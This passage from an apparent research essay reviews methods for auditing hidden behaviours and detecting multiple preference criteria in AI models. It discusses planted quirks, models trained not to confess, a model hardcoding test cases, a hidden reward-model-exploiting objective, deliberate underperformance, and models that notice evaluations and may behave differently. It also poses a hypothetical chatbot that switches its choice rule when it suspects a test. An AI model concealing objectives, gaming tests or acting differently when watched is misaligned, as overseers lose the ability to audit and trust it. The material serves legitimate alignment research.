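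In one model, whose tree used brand, seats and price, the usual count rose after retraining from one to two of the three attributes. From the logit lens readings of the released version, GPT-5.1 wrote a rule based on price alone in four runs out of five, and that rule predicted 56 per cent of the answers. After the model was retrained, GPT-5.1 found both brand and price in four runs out of five, with 74 to 77 per cent accuracy.

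Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. After they removed average differences between the quirks, success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). This held only when the lens was applied to the quirky model alone; when it was applied to the difference from the original model, the correlation with knowledge was 0.16. The DPO models did better than the others on both health and legibility, so the data can't separate the effect of health from other effects of DPO.

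A further check found a problem with the known answers. Among the released Pando models, healthier ones seemed easier for almost every method, including one that used only ten answers and not the model itself, so fluency can't have helped there. Wang and colleagues attributed the pattern to simple rules, which are easier to guess and also do less damage when a model learns them. Some trees were simpler than they looked, because both branches below a field led to the same answer. For 10 of the 20 trees with two levels, a rule with one field reproduced all 100 test answers. A method that reported one field for such a model would describe its behaviour correctly but still lose marks.

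They also built their own models by giving Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases in medical questions, based on the patient's race, gender or age. One of their tools was the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information. For the race bias, models with better medical accuracy gave more revealing readings (a correlation of 0.49). For gender and age, models with better chat quality gave less revealing ones (−0.40 and −0.49). Model quality therefore seems to matter, but the direction varied with the bias and the measure of quality.

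### How to build an agent for a cycle test

Wang and colleagues give three pieces of advice: use DPO rather than imitation, don't mix in general chat data without a good reason, and merge the trained model part of the way back towards the original. Merging averages the two sets of weights:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

In one model, the age bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but it fell below the required level at q = 0.6. Anyone merging an agent with three planted criteria would have to measure all three again afterwards, since one might weaken before the others.

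The advice against mixing is less secure for a cycle test. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked various models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had an AI judge group the answers to each question into incompatible positions. They summarised the result with the formula Chawla and colleagues use for an effective number of orderings. Frontier models held about 1.06 positions per question. Narrow fine-tuning multiplied that figure by 1.1 to 2.3. When asked who it was, a model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible answers.

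A model in that state could easily show cyclic preferences without having several criteria. Graham and colleagues restored normal coherence in both models they tried by mixing ordinary data into the training, though two models is a small sample. Wang and colleagues object that mixing leaves traces in a model's written reasoning, but those traces seem a smaller problem here than contradictory choices.

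Wang and colleagues also cite a finding by Tan and others that many published built models have less coherent preferences than the models they came from. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) measures this for its own models. This measurement is essential for a cycle test, because researchers might mistake a loss of coherence for a second criterion. They should run the test on the original model and on one given the same amount of training on a single criterion.

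Training may also leave old goals in place. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model that was trained to serve the user above all but still claimed to serve the grader on 5 per cent of questions and OpenAI's leadership on 7 per cent. If a test detected more than one criterion in that model, the result would be hard to dismiss as a false positive.

### Audits that look for one hidden behaviour

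The studies so far mostly test whether a tool's output contains the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator using the tool would find the answer. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into the model with either transcripts or documents. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a method called KTO, which also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. This gave 56 models.

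The investigator, an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, used whatever tools it had, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any one of them was right. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The table shows how its success rate changed, compared with ordinary conversation, when it had tools that read or alter the network's internal activity.

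| Behaviour installed with | Trained not to confess by | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

The best tool raised overall success from 35.5 to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, and did not use the audited model's internals.

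The investigator failed to use good evidence from some internal tools. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. With another tool, pushing a model's activity in an "honest" direction often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Ablation carries the same risk in a cycle test, because it can create the inconsistency that the tester then explains.

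Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a 2025 auditing game in which Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the reward models that score its answers. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. This is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent. The game also can't be repeated with the same people once they know the objective. In a later game, questioning models without access to their internals wasn't enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

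Neither the game nor *AuditBench* measures false alarms. Every model in them has something to find, and *AuditBench* doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A method that counts criteria, by contrast, would have to stop at the correct number.

### Two explanations for a failure

If a method fails to find the three criteria in a small language model trained to choose by their majority vote, the method may be too weak. It would then do worse on a frontier model whose criteria are subtler and harder to separate. But the training may instead have damaged the small model or stored the rule in an odd way, in which case the method might do better on a model that developed its criteria naturally.

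The logit lens results favour the second explanation for that tool. The activation oracle results point in the opposite direction, since the oracle did worst on students of DPO-trained models and on models that had learned the quirk during something like their original training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual built models are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style, which students don't inherit. If so, a failure on the usual built models counts against the oracle, because those models should be easier to read. On the medical models, the direction of the result depended on the bias.

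When a method fails on a simulated chooser, network damage can't explain the failure, because a simulated chooser has no network. For example, tests based on win rates can't distinguish the agent with three noisy estimates from the chatbot with three criteria, and they would have the same limit on a frontier model.

When a method fails on a trained agent, the method may be too weak, or the training may have damaged the agent. Researchers can find out which by installing the same voting rule in four ways: imitation, DPO, merging and a student model. They would need to confirm that every version follows the rule equally often and chats about as well as the original. A method that fails on every version is probably too weak, but one that fails only on the damaged versions is worth testing further.

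### What a positive result is worth

Even for a method that does well on built agents, the value of a positive result depends on the false alarm rate. The rates below are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a cycle test. Assume that half of all frontier models have several criteria and that the test detects 80 per cent of those. If f is the false alarm rate, the chance that a positive result is right is

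(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × f)

| False alarm rate | Chance of several criteria after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 10% | 89% | 18% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. A test that detected every agent with several criteria but kept a false alarm rate of 30 per cent would raise the first figure only from 73 to 77 per cent.

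A test must produce no false alarms on at least 29 single-criterion agents to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its false alarm rate is below 10 per cent. If the rate were 10 per cent, the chance of no false alarms in 29 agents would be just under 5 per cent (0.9²⁹). The agents should include some with uneven noise, short memories and mild training damage, because testing only clean Bradley–Terry choosers would only show that the test works on agents of that kind.

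Detection rates may not carry over either. In *AuditBench*, success varied with how the models were trained, from 51.3 to 22.2 per cent. If a cycle test's detection rate varied as much, with false alarms at 10 per cent and half the tested models having the property it detects, a positive result would be right 84 per cent of the time for models trained one way and 69 per cent for models trained the other. A tester wouldn't know which kind a frontier model most resembled.

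### An unknown combination rule

The detection rate also depends on which rules for combining rewards the researchers gave their agents. Suppose a test catches every agent that takes a majority vote among its criteria and none that adds up its rewards. If four-fifths of the built agents with several criteria vote, the test will detect 80 per cent of the built agents with several criteria. If only a fifth of the frontier models with several criteria vote, it will detect 20 per cent of those models. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, a negative result would then lower the chance that a model has several criteria only from 50 per cent to 47 per cent.

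Researchers should therefore report a separate detection rate for each rule. An overall average mostly reflects their own choice of agents.

### Criteria that shift with context

A built agent normally keeps the same reward weights throughout a test, but a frontier model may not. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the deployment context altered the rate at which models traded one good for another by a median factor of 2.47. The paper's own analysis compared several ways of eliciting preferences and attributed 87.6 per cent of the variance between models to the particular combination of model, elicitation method and outcome. On those figures, a tester may have no single set of weights to recover.

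A shift of that size is enough to make an agent cycle. The delivery robot that weighs speed at 0.6 and safety at 0.4 ranks its three routes A, B, C. Dividing its speed-to-safety ratio by 2.47 changes the weights to about 0.38 and 0.62, and the ranking becomes B, C, A. If a tester asked about A and B in the first context and about C and A in the second, the robot would choose A over B and C over A. It prefers B to C in both contexts, so its choices would form a cycle even though it ranks routes by a weighted sum of two rewards in each context.

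Keeping the context fixed would remove that cycle, but it would also limit the result to one context, which may explain little about how the model behaves elsewhere. The mixture counts for open models have the same problem, because they differed from task to task. Some choices may express no preference at all. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o had seemed to value the lives of people from some countries over others but, once given a neutral option, chose it every time.

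### Models that suspect a test

Frontier models, unlike simulated choosers, can often tell when they are being tested, and a long series of forced choices between pairs looks a lot like a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

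A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing changes in behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figure was 36 per cent. As cheema reasonably objects, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed.

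The size of the effect can determine whether a test finds a cycle. Suppose the chatbot takes a majority vote in normal use but adds up its points when it suspects a test, so as to look consistent. The vote favours draft C over draft A, but the total favours A. If the chatbot switched methods in 43 per cent of comparisons, it would still choose C over A 57 per cent of the time, and the test would find the cycle. If it switched in 96 per cent, it would choose C over A only 4 per cent of the time, and the tester would see a ranking with no cycle. Suspicion could also cause a false alarm if a model that normally uses one criterion also began to weigh what it thought the tester wanted.

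Researchers could build this problem into their agents by training some to vote only when a prompt contains no sign of a test. They would have to choose the prompts carefully. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to have unspoken awareness of tests and to produce a marker that interpretability tools try to predict. On one benchmark, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the marker almost perfectly, so a tool could have scored well there by detecting the first word.
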